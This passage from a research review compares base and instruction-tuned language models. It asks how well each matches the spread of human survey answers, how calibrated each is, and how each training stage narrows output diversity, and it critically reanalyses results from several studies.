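| Tulu (from LLaMA) | SFT | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | Base | 1.20 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | RLHF | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Llama 2 13B | Base | 1.19 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | RLHF | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 7B | Base | 1.40 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 7B IT | SFT and RLHF | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
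| davinci-002 | Base | 1.24 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Not known | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.59 |

People's answers had an average entropy of 0.99 in the United States and 0.96 in Japan and Germany. All five base models were overdispersed on average, at 1.19 to 1.40. The tuned models ranged from 0.51 to 1.15, and all were underdispersed except Alpaca, which stayed above the human average. Tulu started from the same family of base models as Alpaca and also had only supervised fine-tuning, but its entropy fell to 0.67, so the amount of narrowing evidently depends on more than the stage of training.

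Every base model's answers were closer to Americans' answers than its tuned version's were. But even the closest base model was 0.36 from the Americans, farther than Japanese people, who were 0.26 from them on the same scale. The OpenAI comparison is less certain because Sorensen and colleagues could not confirm that davinci-002 is the base model of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

A model's average entropy can be close to the human average even when its answers match human answers poorly. The tuned Gemma's average entropy of 0.81 is closer to the Americans' 0.99 than the base model's 1.40 is, but its distance from the Americans' answer distributions is much larger.

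On the personality items, some base models' answers were more spread out than people's and others' were less. People's answers had an average entropy of 1.23. Gemma's base model (1.47) and LLaMA (1.40) were above that, the Llama 2 13B base model (1.22) almost matched it, and Llama 2 7B (1.04) and davinci-002 (0.82) were below it. A strong bias toward particular answer letters could explain the narrow spread of the last two, as it did for the small models in the census test.

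### How much of the fit is only flatness

A base model could match people's answers better than its tuned version just because its own answers are flatter. To check this, Sorensen and colleagues randomly reassigned each model's probabilities among the options of a question. For instance, 30/27/23/20 might become 23/30/20/27. This keeps the entropy the same but removes any connection between the probabilities and what the options mean. If a model's real answers are no closer to people's than its shuffled ones, its fit comes entirely from its spread.

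Shuffling a model's shares among the answers raises its distance from people more when its distribution is narrow than when it is flat, even if both models rank the answers by popularity equally well. A uniform distribution's distance would not change. On the invented question from the first section, people split 40/35/15/10. The base-like model has a total variation distance of 0.18 from them and the tuned-like model 0.57, and both put the options in the right order. Averaged over all 24 ways of shuffling, the base-like model's distance rises by 0.07 to 0.25, level with the uniform baseline, and the tuned-like model's rises by 0.15 to 0.72. The tuned-like model's distance rises more because its single large share now usually falls on an answer that fewer people chose.

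In the real data, shuffling moved the base models 0.07 to 0.14 further from Americans. Their unshuffled distances were therefore 16% to 27% shorter than flatness alone would produce. This effect is real but modest, and some of it may not come from knowledge of opinion. Some of the questions end with an option like "Depends on the situation", which the interviewer accepted only if the respondent volunteered it. Presumably few people chose these options, so a model that gives less probability to later letters would fit such questions better than its shuffled version does, whatever the question was about. Ruling this out would require reordering the options before asking the model.

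The shuffled figures also explain why the base models were closer to Americans than the tuned ones. The Llama 2 13B base model was 0.16 closer than its chat version both before and after shuffling. Gemma's lead was also 0.16 both times, and in the other four comparisons the base model's lead grew. The lead was at least as large when the models' outputs carried no information about the questions, so it came from the base models' flatter distributions. The test gives no evidence that they were better than the tuned models at predicting which answers people prefer.

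The personality items show most clearly that a model's answers can be spread about as widely as people's without matching them. Llama 2 13B had almost the human level of entropy, but its distance from people was 0.42 both before and after shuffling, so its answers fit no better than random ones with the same spread. For davinci-002, shuffling brought the answers closer to people's, from 0.60 to 0.55. LLaMA did much better, at 0.22 before shuffling and 0.34 after, although its answers were more spread out than people's.

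Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, repeated the distance and entropy comparison on Mistral 7B. They also tested Janus, which they had trained from the same base model on 197,000 example replies. Each instruction came with three descriptions of what a user might value and a different reply for each. Both Janus and the standard Mistral 7B Instruct were further from the human answers than the base model was, but Janus had lost only about half as much similarity. Its entropy also stayed closer than Instruct's to that of people and of the base model. This fits the expectation that supervised fine-tuning narrows answers less when the examples are more varied, but it isn't a clean test of variety because the two tuned models' training data also differed in other ways.

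### Questions sorted by how much people disagree

SimBench (Hu et al., 2025) makes the comparison on individual questions instead of averages. Its 20 datasets include opinion polls, moral dilemmas, choices between gambles and ratings of jokes, from people in more than 130 countries. Each prompt names the population, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, which should reduce the extra spread that comes from leaving the respondents unspecified. The researchers tested 45 models, including 13 pairs of base and tuned models. A score of 0 means a model does no better than the uniform baseline, and 100 means a perfect match.

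| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.8 | −12.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.8 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.9 | 20.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 12.3 | 23.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.3 | 27.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.1 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.2 | 16.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.7 | −1.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7.7 | 18.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.5 | 18.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.6 | −21.4 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 13.8 | 9.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 15.9 | 18.3 |

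The best base model, OLMo 2 32B, scored 15.9, and the best tuned model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Most base models beat the uniform baseline, which is better than one would expect from the census test, but the margin was small. Llama 3.1 70B removed only about 1% of the baseline's error.

Hu and colleagues report that scores generally rise with the logarithm of model size for both base and tuned models. The Qwen base models follow this trend well, but in the Llama and Gemma families the largest base model scored below a smaller one. Tuned models gained much more from size than base models did, and overtook them somewhere above 10 billion parameters.

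The researchers then grouped the questions by the normalized entropy of the human answers. Where people largely agreed, the tuned models scored up to 40 points higher than their base models. This advantage shrank steadily as disagreement grew and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, above which the base models did better. The correlation between human entropy and the gain from tuning was −0.94. The average entropy of the human groups in OpinionQA is roughly 0.7 to 0.85, so many ordinary poll questions lie close to the point where tuning made no difference.

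Hu and colleagues attribute this to RLHF's mode-seeking objective, and conclude that tuned models discard the diversity of human answers that base models keep. But the pattern can arise even if neither model adjusts its spread to the question. Suppose a base model answers every yes-or-no question 50/50, and a tuned model always puts all its probability on the more popular answer. The table shows each model's total variation distance from the distribution of human answers.

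| People's split | Normalized entropy | Always 50/50 | Always 100/0 | Gain from tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95/5 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 90/10 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 75/25 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 60/40 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.30 |
| 50/50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

These two hypothetical models reproduce the trade-off even though each has a fixed spread, with the crossover at an entropy of 0.81. The hypothetical base model does well on divisive questions because its fixed spread happens to be right for them. So SimBench's main finding fits equally well whether real base models follow human disagreement or ignore it.

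Some tuned models come close to the imaginary one. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), people and 25 models chose between two actions in described situations. Where people split about evenly, many of the models differed from them by close to 50 percentage points, the largest gap possible. For most models, the gap shrank considerably as people came closer to agreement. The study tested no base models.

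In a regression by Hu and colleagues, the base models' distance from people fell by about 0.25 as human entropy rose from 0 to 1, while the tuned models' distance rose by about 0.10. A fixed 50/50 answer would have a much steeper slope than the base models did. Between a 90/10 question and a 50/50 question, its distance falls by 0.40 while entropy rises by only 0.53, a rate of about 0.75 per unit of entropy. The base models were therefore not just giving uniform answers. Either they were closer to people than uniform answers would be where people agree, or they were further away where people are evenly split, for example because they favored certain letters. Their positive scores suggest that the first happened at least some of the time. A direct test would compare the entropy of a base model's answers with that of people's, question by question. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues looked at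 this on the census questions and found that the base models' entropy barely changed between questions.

### What the average gain from tuning consists of

Across the pairs, tuning raised the SimBench score by 4.72 points on average. Hu and colleagues used a mediation analysis to divide this gain into two parts. They estimated that tuning lowers the normalized entropy of a model's answers by 0.11, and that the score rises by 15.6 points per unit of entropy when everything else in the regression stays the same. Multiplying the two gives a loss of about 1.74 points through reduced entropy. The remaining effect of tuning was a gain of 6.46 points, which they think probably comes from following instructions better.

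The arithmetic is correct, but the larger part may be mislabelled. The 6.46 points include the effect of any difference between the base and tuned models other than entropy and the control variables. One such difference is that base models were measured by token probabilities and tuned models by the percentages they stated. The entropy drop of 0.11 has a similar problem, because it compares the spread of a base model's own answers with the spread a tuned model describes, and a tuned model can describe much more disagreement than its answers contain. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* found that asking a tuned model for a description gave less than half the error of pooling its individual answers.

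The method also affects what one can learn from OLMo 2, for which Hu and colleagues tested every stage of tuning.

| OLMo 2 | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 2.6 | −11.4 | −19.6 | −21.4 |
| 13B | 13.8 | −20.5 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| 32B | 15.9 | 11.3 | 19.8 | 18.3 |

All three models scored lower after supervised fine-tuning. The method also switched to stated percentages at that point, so the drop could come from the training or the new method. The later stages all used stated percentages, so their scores are comparable. Preference tuning raised the scores of the two larger models and lowered that of the smallest. It evidently made the larger models better at describing how people answer, whatever its effect on the spread of their own answers.

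Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on a large collection of psychology experiments, may be a cleaner comparison. Hu and colleagues class it as a base model, so they presumably read its token probabilities. It scored 8.5, while the original base model scored 1.2. Like a base model, it did better where people disagreed than where they agreed. If both models were measured the same way, fine-tuning improved the fit without removing the advantage on divisive questions.

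### Measuring both kinds of model in both ways

Separating the effect of tuning from the effect of the method requires token probabilities and stated numbers from both the base and the tuned model in each pair. SimBench has three of these four measurements, because Hu and colleagues never asked base models to state percentages.

Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, took all four measurements on a related task. They gave models ten facts about a real but anonymous person from the US census, such as age, sex and place of birth, and asked whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. People with the same description have different incomes, so a good model should give a probability that matches the share of them who earn more than that amount. The researchers tested eight pairs of base and tuned models on 160,000 people. In one version,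 they read the probabilities the model gave to the letters A and B and averaged over both orders of the answers. In the other, they asked the model for the probability as a number between 0 and 1.

With letter probabilities, the base models were underconfident, staying close to 50/50 for nearly everyone, while the tuned models were overconfident, often giving a probability near 0 or 1. For Llama 3 70B, the base model's confidence averaged 7 percentage points below its accuracy, and the tuned model's averaged 22 points above.

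The table shows each model's calibration error (lower is better). To calculate it, Cruz and colleagues sorted a model's predictions into ten bins and compared the average prediction in each bin with the share of people in it who earned more than $50,000.

| Model | Letters, base | Letters, tuned | Stated number, base | Stated number, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
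| Llama 3 70B | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Yi 34B | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

When both models answer with letters, tuning makes calibration worse in six of the eight pairs. When both state a number, tuning makes calibration worse in four pairs and better in four. When the base model's letters are compared with the tuned model's stated number, as in SimBench, tuning appears to improve calibration in five pairs. The choice of method can therefore reverse the apparent effect of tuning on most pairs.

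Five of the eight base models were also better calibrated when they stated a number than when they answered with a letter. The base models in SimBench might have scored higher if the researchers had asked them for percentages. This is less certain for a whole answer distribution, because the model then has to produce several numbers that add up to 100. When they stated numbers, the base models tended to be overconfident, so the excess width in their letter probabilities depends partly on how the question is asked and isn't a fixed property of what they learned in pretraining.

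A base model's answers can all be close to 50/50, yet the small differences between them can still show who is more likely to earn more. Cruz and colleagues measured how often a model gives a higher probability of high income to a randomly chosen high earner than to a randomly chosen low earner, where guessing would score 50%. With letter probabilities, Llama 3 70B scored 86% both before and after tuning, and Mixtral 8x22B scored 85% both times. Tuning moved these models' answers towards 0 and 1 without improving the order in which they ranked people.

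Pooled calibration doesn't require a model to tell people apart, so a model can also have relatively low calibration error but rank people poorly. The Gemma 2B base model has the lowest calibration error of any base model that answered with letters, at 0.14, yet it ranked people correctly only 62% of the time.

One of their experiments bears on whether spread follows real uncertainty. They gave Mixtral 8x7B only two facts about each person, place of birth and race, and then added more facts two at a time. Income is much harder to predict from two facts than from ten, so a good model should become more confident as facts are added. Both the base and tuned versions did, but the standard deviation of the base model's answers was only 0.02 to 0.06 throughout, compared with 0.16 to 0.41 for the tuned model. The base model's spread therefore changed in the right direction, but its answers stayed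 very close to 50/50.

This is the best evidence that the spread of a base model's answers responds to real variation among people. It comes from one model and one question about income, and opinions may be harder to predict. Still, it suggests that the near-uniform averages in the reordering tests could hide weak but correct leanings, which entropy is a poor way to detect. The prompts also identified the people as US residents who took part in a 2018 survey, yet the base models' answers were still too flat. This is evidence against the idea that their excess spread comes mainly from not knowing who is answering.

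### Why good calibration on facts doesn't carry over

*GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) used part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, to compare GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training. Before post-training, the probability the model gave to an answer generally matched how often answers with that probability were correct. Post-training made the match significantly worse.

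Base models may still be poorly calibrated about opinions, since a model that treats a survey question as an exam question with an unknown key may spread its probability far too evenly across the options. The base models that Cruz and colleagues tested overestimated the uncertainty in a task much closer to a poll, where the right answer is a share of the population. Outsiders can't check how GPT-4's base model would have done on such a task.

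Nakkiran and colleagues found that even on factual questions, base models lost their good calibration when they wrote out a chain of reasoning before answering. Their theory is that a base model will be calibrated if it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer. This is hard to predict when the answer depends on reasoning the model hasn't written yet. Some of the overconfidence of current reasoning models may therefore come from reasoning before they answer, not only from tuning.

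*The Alignment Tax* (2026) compared how much the written answers of the base and tuned versions of Qwen3-14B vary on factual questions. It sampled ten answers from each version to each of 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The base model's ten answers to a question fell into 9.26 groups on average, and the tuned model's into 3.58. All ten answers fell into one group on 28.5% of the questions for the tuned model and 1% for the base model.

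The paper is probably too generous in interpreting the base model's variety as real diversity in what it knows. It grouped answers by how many pairs of neighboring words they shared, so two answers that said the same thing in different words would count as different. Variety is also not good in itself when a question has a correct answer. The result does confirm, using the same method for both models, that tuning makes answers more alike, but it includes no human distribution to compare them with.

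### A choice with no right answer

Picking a random number is a task with no correct answer. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) used exact token probabilities to compare how 15 base models and their tuned versions chose among 30 numbers. All 15 tuned models were further from an even spread than their base models. Several base models were close to even, including Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, whose total variation distances from uniform were 0.079 and 0.107.

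Since the method was almost the same for both versions, this is good evidence that tuning itself narrows a model's answers. The tuned models did not all favor the same numbers, and the base model's probabilities didn't predict which number its tuned version would favor. So tuning did more than sharpen existing preferences. If the same were true of opinions, no single temperature setting could restore the base model's answers. But numbers are a special case, because a base model that gives 30 options almost equal probability leaves very little for tuning to sharpen. On many survey questions, it may at least slightly favor the answer most people give.

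## Sampled answers at each stage of training

Researchers measure how varied a model's longer answers are by having it answer the same question repeatedly and comparing the results. Several studies from 2026 did this with models whose developers had published a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. In most of these studies, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) reduced variety more than any other stage. But base models also failed some of the tests, and their answers became much more alike when the prompt resembled a chat.

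### Sampling from a stated distribution

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee told models how often to give each answer, for example A 70% of the time and B 30%. They tested the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on five target distributions, with 200 separate answers for each. The base models first saw three example questions with answers, because they don't reliably follow a bare instruction. The tuned models got the request as an ordinary chat message.

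The table shows the total variation distance between the answers and the target for two of the pairs. For comparison, it includes two imaginary models, one that spreads its answers evenly regardless of the target and one that always gives the most likely answer.

| Target (%) | Always even | Always the top answer | Llama base | Llama tuned | Mistral base | Mistral tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
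| 20/20/20/20/20 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 50/50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| 70/30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| 40/10/0/10/40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| 50/20/10/10/10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Mean | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

Qwen's base model averaged 0.20 and its tuned model 0.54. On every target, the tuned Qwen was exactly as far off as a model that always gives the top answer.

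All three base models missed both uneven five-option targets by at least 0.30, so some of the failure was present before tuning. Their average error of about 0.20 is worse than the 0.18 they would have scored by ignoring the instruction and answering evenly. They did follow the instruction to some extent, because all three came closer than an even spread to both the 70/30 target and the 40/10/0/10/40 one.

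This test measures instruction-following more than opinion. The prompt gives the target percentage, so a model can pass without any information about a population if it can turn that percentage into a token probability. A survey question gives no target, so the spread of answers has to come from what the model learned about people. A base model that fails this test could therefore still reproduce the spread of opinion in its training text, and passing doesn't show that a tuned model is right about the public.

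### How the error grows with tuning

Jang and colleagues ran the same five targets on each stage of OLMo 2 7B. The average error was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. SFT and DPO each account for a little over 40% of the rise. Each stage starts from the model the previous one produced, so these figures don't show what DPO would have done on its own. SFT seems to be enough to cause the problem, since Mistral's tuned model shows it and public descriptions of its post-training mention no RLHF.

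Extra training doesn't by itself raise the error. The researchers tested Qwen2.5-Coder, which started from the same base model as the tuned Qwen and then trained on trillions of further tokens that weren't instructions. Its error was 0.168, slightly lower than the base model's 0.203 and far lower than the tuned model's 0.540. Something specific to post-training therefore probably caused the tuned model's higher error.

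They also varied the amount of tuning directly. Subtracting the base model's parameters from the tuned model's gives the change made by tuning. Adding half of that change to the base model gives a half-tuned model, and adding 1.25 times the change gives a model tuned further than the released one. For OLMo 2 the change came from SFT alone, and for Qwen2.5 it came from all of post-training.

| Share of the change applied | OLMo 2, error | OLMo 2, probability of top answer | Qwen2.5, error | Qwen2.5, probability of top answer |
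|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 0.236 | 0.40 | 0.198 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.254 | 0.43 | 0.291 | 0.64 |
| 1 (released model) | 0.317 | 0.48 | 0.459 | 0.85 |
| 1.25 | 0.410 | 0.55 | 0.519 | 0.95 |

Both columns rise steadily, which is good evidence that the change in the parameters causes the narrowing, although the most extreme values, 0.55 and 0.95, belong to unreleased models. Every version got the same prompt with three examples, so the prompt can't explain the rise. But when Qwen's base and tuned models got the same prompt, the error rose by 0.26 instead of 0.34, so roughly a quarter of the earlier gap came from using the chat format for the tuned model.

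The researchers conclude that tuning amplifies a tendency the base models already have, which fits Qwen better than OLMo 2. A model that hit all five targets perfectly would give its top answer an average probability of 0.46. Qwen's base model was above this, so its spread of answers was already too narrow on average, while OLMo 2's was below it and too wide. After SFT, OLMo 2 was close to 0.46 but its error had grown, so it must have favored some wrong answers or been too narrow on some targets and too wide on others.

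### Describing what a model can't sample

Tuned models are much better at describing a distribution than at sampling from it. Jang and colleagues used eight prompts to ask GPT-4o for one answer at a time, and in some they pointed out its bias or gave it examples. The average error was at least 0.43 with every prompt. When they asked for a list of 20 answers or for the percentages, the error was 0.03.

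GPT-4o seems to treat a stated distribution as a hint about which answer is right. Without instructions, it favored A over B by odds of about 670 to 1. When it was told to answer A 70% of the time, the odds rose to about 2.5 million to 1.

Reasoning step by step didn't help much either. One prompt told the model to think of a random number between 0 and 1, then answer A if the number was below 0.7 and B otherwise. The model followed the procedure correctly, but all its numbers fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so it answered A every time.

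A list is easier because the model can balance each new item against the ones it has already written. Separate calls share no memory, so any variety has to come from the token probabilities. The lists still weren't random. GPT-4o put the items in nearly the same order each time, and its coin flips mostly alternated between heads and tails. When the list had only one item, the failure was as severe as with separate calls.

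This gap also exists before tuning, though it is smaller. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B had an average error of 0.08 when it wrote lists of 20 and 0.19 when it gave separate answers. The tuned version's errors were 0.06 and 0.34. Tuning barely changed how well the model could describe the targets but made it much worse at sampling from them.

Unlike copying percentages from a prompt, describing public opinion requires some knowledge of it. On 100 OpinionQA questions, GPT-4o's descriptions were an average of 0.22 from the real answers, compared with 0.46 for answers it gave one at a time in the role of different respondents. The two errors were almost uncorrelated across questions. Even on the 25 questions it described worst, its descriptions were closer to the real answers, at 0.34 against 0.49. So the narrowness of its sampled answers doesn't come mainly from ignorance of the topic.

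Some of that knowledge can reach the sampled answers. GPT-4o's error fell from 0.46 to 0.36 when the order of the options and the wording of the question varied between calls. The same changes moved Qwen3-8B's pooled answers towards the distribution the model itself described, and they ended up closer to that than to an even spread. This suggests that the changes did more than add noise, which can also reduce error when a model's answers are too narrow. Reordering can hide a weak preference in a base model, as the census test showed, but in a tuned model it may bring out opinions that one fixed prompt suppresses.

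### Why studies disagree about the stage

The stated-distribution test divides the damage about equally between SFT and DPO. Studies of open-ended answers mostly put more of it on SFT.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked models for one-word replies to 96 prompts such as "Name a tree". Most of the study covers 105 finished models, which gave very similar answers. For 20 of the categories, psychologists had recorded the first answers of American students. In 18 of these, the models' most common answer made up a larger share of replies than the students' most common answer did. "Oak" made up 95% of the models' trees and 31% of the students'. To find out where the similarity between models comes from, Parikh sampled 20 answers per prompt at each training stage of several open models and measured the answers' entropy.

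*I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) measures the variety of longer replies by how hard they are to predict from one another. A set of answers to the same prompt gets a low score if a separate base model can easily predict the last answer from the earlier ones. A second factor lowers the score of incoherent text, so that gibberish doesn't count as variety.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested two versions of Olmo 3 7B: Think, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and Instruct, which answers directly. They measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning, across 15 tasks ranging from summarizing to answering questions about values.

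| Model and measure | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, error on stated targets (Jang and colleagues) | 0.236 | 0.321 | 0.411 | 0.442 |
| OLMo 2 7B, variety of replies (Khoriaty and colleagues) | 0.481 | 0.329 | 0.286 | 0.281 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, entropy of one-word answers in bits (Parikh) | 3.19 | 1.35 | 1.15 | 1.09 |
| Olmo 3 7B, entropy of one-word answers in bits (Parikh) | 3.04 | 1.87 | 1.49 | 1.43 |
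| Tülu 3 8B, entropy of one-word answers in bits (Parikh) | 3.92 | 2.93 | 2.88 | 3.00 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think, variety as % of base (Karouzos and colleagues) | 100 | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, variety as % of base (Karouzos and colleagues) | 100 | 62 | 39 | 34 |

The first two rows come from the same four checkpoints, but SFT accounts for 41% of the total change in one and 76% in the other, so some of the disagreement comes from what each study measures. A likely reason for the gap is that SFT teaches a model to write in one assistant's voice, which makes long replies more alike in many ways at once. The stated-distribution test measures only a single choice, which preference tuning can sharpen further.

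The way researchers prompt base models probably exaggerates the effect of SFT in some studies. Parikh ran the base models as plain text completion, and notes that part of the change from base to SFT is the model learning to answer at all. The base model of Tülu 3 gave the most popular answer only 5% of the time, and its entropy was 3.92 bits, close to the maximum of 4.32 for 20 samples. Much of that variety may be text that doesn't answer the question. Khoriaty and colleagues also gave base models the bare prompt and tuned models a chat format. Jang and colleagues gave their base models worked examples, which may be one reason SFT appears to have a smaller effect in their study.

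Training data also affects variety. Karouzos and colleagues point out that Think's SFT data consists of reasoning written by only two other models, while Instruct's comes from more sources. Think lost 62% of the base model's variety at SFT and then hardly changed. Instruct lost 38% at SFT and another 23% at DPO, which left it at about the same level as Think. Asking the Think models to answer without reasoning first didn't restore any variety, so the reasoning format alone doesn't explain the narrowing.

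The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of broader data, however, because Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model. Its 62% comes from one round of training that narrowed the answers and a second that partly widened them. This suggests that more varied examples can undo some of the loss, but it doesn't show how much variety a base model would keep if it trained on the broader data from the start.

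A third group of Olmo 3 models was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO. These models kept 93% of the base model's variety on average. Those with code rewards kept 88%, and those with rewards for following formatting instructions kept 99%. The training had no KL penalty, so in theory a model could have learned to give only the highest-rewarded answer. But most of the rewards were for things like correct mathematics or working code, so they put little pressure on how the models wrote about other subjects.

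### Whether the base model already had the favorite answer

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue that SFT narrows a model's answers by fixing it on ones it already favored, rather than by teaching it new ones. They gave three base models the start of a metaphor to complete, such as "time is". With a plain introduction, Llama 3.1 8B's answers ranged from a rubber band to a worm. When the text began with "Sure! Happy to help", 87% of its answers described time as a river. No parameters had changed, so the base model must already have associated that answer with a helpful assistant.

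In a second experiment, the same base model was fine-tuned on about 1,000 examples, including 30 metaphors, none of them about the topics tested later. The tuned model still settled on a favorite metaphor for four of the five topics. Adding one metaphor per topic to the training data raised that image's share to between 48% and 92% when the model already favored it. When the added metaphor compared time to a sandwich, the model did not adopt it and kept comparing time to a river.

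Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, found something similar with random choices, such as rolling a die or picking a digit. They introduced each of 15 tasks in 100 ways, from formal to playful. The base models of OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 gave a different distribution of answers for each introduction. After SFT, the distribution was almost the same for every introduction, and it was close to what the base model had produced for one of them. DPO and reinforcement learning mostly concentrated probability on options that were already likely after SFT.

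This may explain why *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* found that a base model's probabilities didn't predict its tuned version's favorite number. The favorite may have shown up only under a different prompt. But Samanta and colleagues chose the closest match out of 100 after seeing the tuned model's answers, and with that many candidates a fairly close match is likely anyway.

The one-word census is a cleaner check because it compares probabilities without requiring the base model to produce a valid answer. For each category, Parikh took about six popular answers and checked which one the base model gave the highest probability. It was the most popular answer overall in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance. For Olmo 3.1 32B, the figure was 68% both before and after SFT, but that answer's average share of the six answers' total probability rose from 0.44 to 0.58, so SFT sharpened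 the model's preferences without making them more conventional.

SFT can also introduce favorites. Five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor were enough to make Fortier and colleagues' model use it. When Parikh asked for any word, the Olmo 3.1 32B base model never said "serendipity" in 199 answers, but after SFT it was the most common reply, at 14%. The word appears in only 395 of 2.15 million SFT examples. So "reveals and amplifies" probably describes most of what SFT does, but not all of it.

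The spread of a base model's answers to an opinion survey depends on who seems to be writing, as the theory predicts. If the prompt looks like the start of an assistant's reply, the spread can be almost as narrow as a tuned model's. The result of comparing base and tuned models therefore depends on which of the base model's many distributions the researchers elicited.

### Stances in free text

Answers can vary in wording without varying in opinion. On PRISM, a set of conversations about values and contested topics, the Think version of Olmo 3 showed 78% less variety in meaning than the base model. Yet its answers to the same prompt still contradicted each other more often than they agreed, which was not true of the Instruct version. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether the contradictions reflected different viewpoints or just inconsistency. Finding out what happens to opinions requires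 classifying the position each answer takes.

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) sampled five answers from Llama 2 7B and five from its chat version to each of 434 disputed questions, such as whether the wage gap is a myth. GPT-4 labeled each answer "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The base model mostly answered "yes" or "no" and gave relatively few "both" answers, while most of the chat model's answers were "both". The chat model's answers to the same question also agreed with each other much more often.

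The chat model's stance therefore varied less across answers, but each answer contained more than one view. The additional views are probably due largely to length, as the chat model's replies averaged 412 words and the base model's 37. Putting three example exchanges with an assistant in the prompt also made the base model's stances more consistent, without any tuning.

This changes how to read the narrow results from multiple-choice surveys. Most survey questions have no "both" option, so a chat model that would normally present two sides has to pick one. If it picks the same one every time, it looks nearly certain, although it might not have taken a side in a free answer. The base model's mixture of "yes" and "no" looks more like a divided public, but Lake and colleagues didn't compare it with how people answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether the base model said "yes" more often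 on questions where more people would.

Whether tuning makes a model more neutral can depend on the training data. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) repeatedly tested Llama 3 and Qwen3 models during training with 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. They fine-tuned the same base models on two datasets. WildChat contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, which tended to answer such questions neutrally, and Alpaca contains artificial tasks and replies. On immigration, WildChat raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama's share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, almost all of it in the first 9% of training. Alpaca raised that share by 1 point and the share of answers supporting immigration by 15 points.

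Bhatia and colleagues found that ordinary preference tuning changed these stances less. They also found that the preferred and rejected replies in common preference datasets usually take nearly the same position. The reweighting formula predicts little change in that case, because the reward is nearly the same for different positions. When the researchers built a dataset where the two replies disagreed, preference tuning did shift the model's stances.

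Some of the reported shifts from ordinary preference data are not that small, however. On climate change, support rose by 20 points with PPO, a standard RLHF algorithm, and by 27 points with SimPO, a simplified relative of DPO. DPO moved about 10 points from neutral to opposed. SFT may set a model's opinions first, but the choice of algorithm afterwards can still matter a good deal.

### Whether recent base models are a clean starting point

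All these comparisons treat the base model as the state before tuning. This is less accurate for recent models such as Olmo 3, whose midtraining already included instruction data. Ettinger and colleagues tested the effect of such data by training on 100 billion tokens with and without it. The version trained with instruction data scored higher on every group of base-model tests, so developers have a good reason to include it.

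They did leave out the markers that separate the user's messages from the assistant's. Models trained with these markers kept producing them in ordinary text, which badly hurt their scores. As a result, a base model like Olmo 3 may have been trained on many assistant replies without showing any obvious sign of it.

Chatbot text can also get into a base model's training data by accident, since the web contains a lot of it. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats OpenAI's davinci-002 as a relatively clean base model, but says it is impossible to rule out that the newer Llama and Mistral base models were trained on other models' output.

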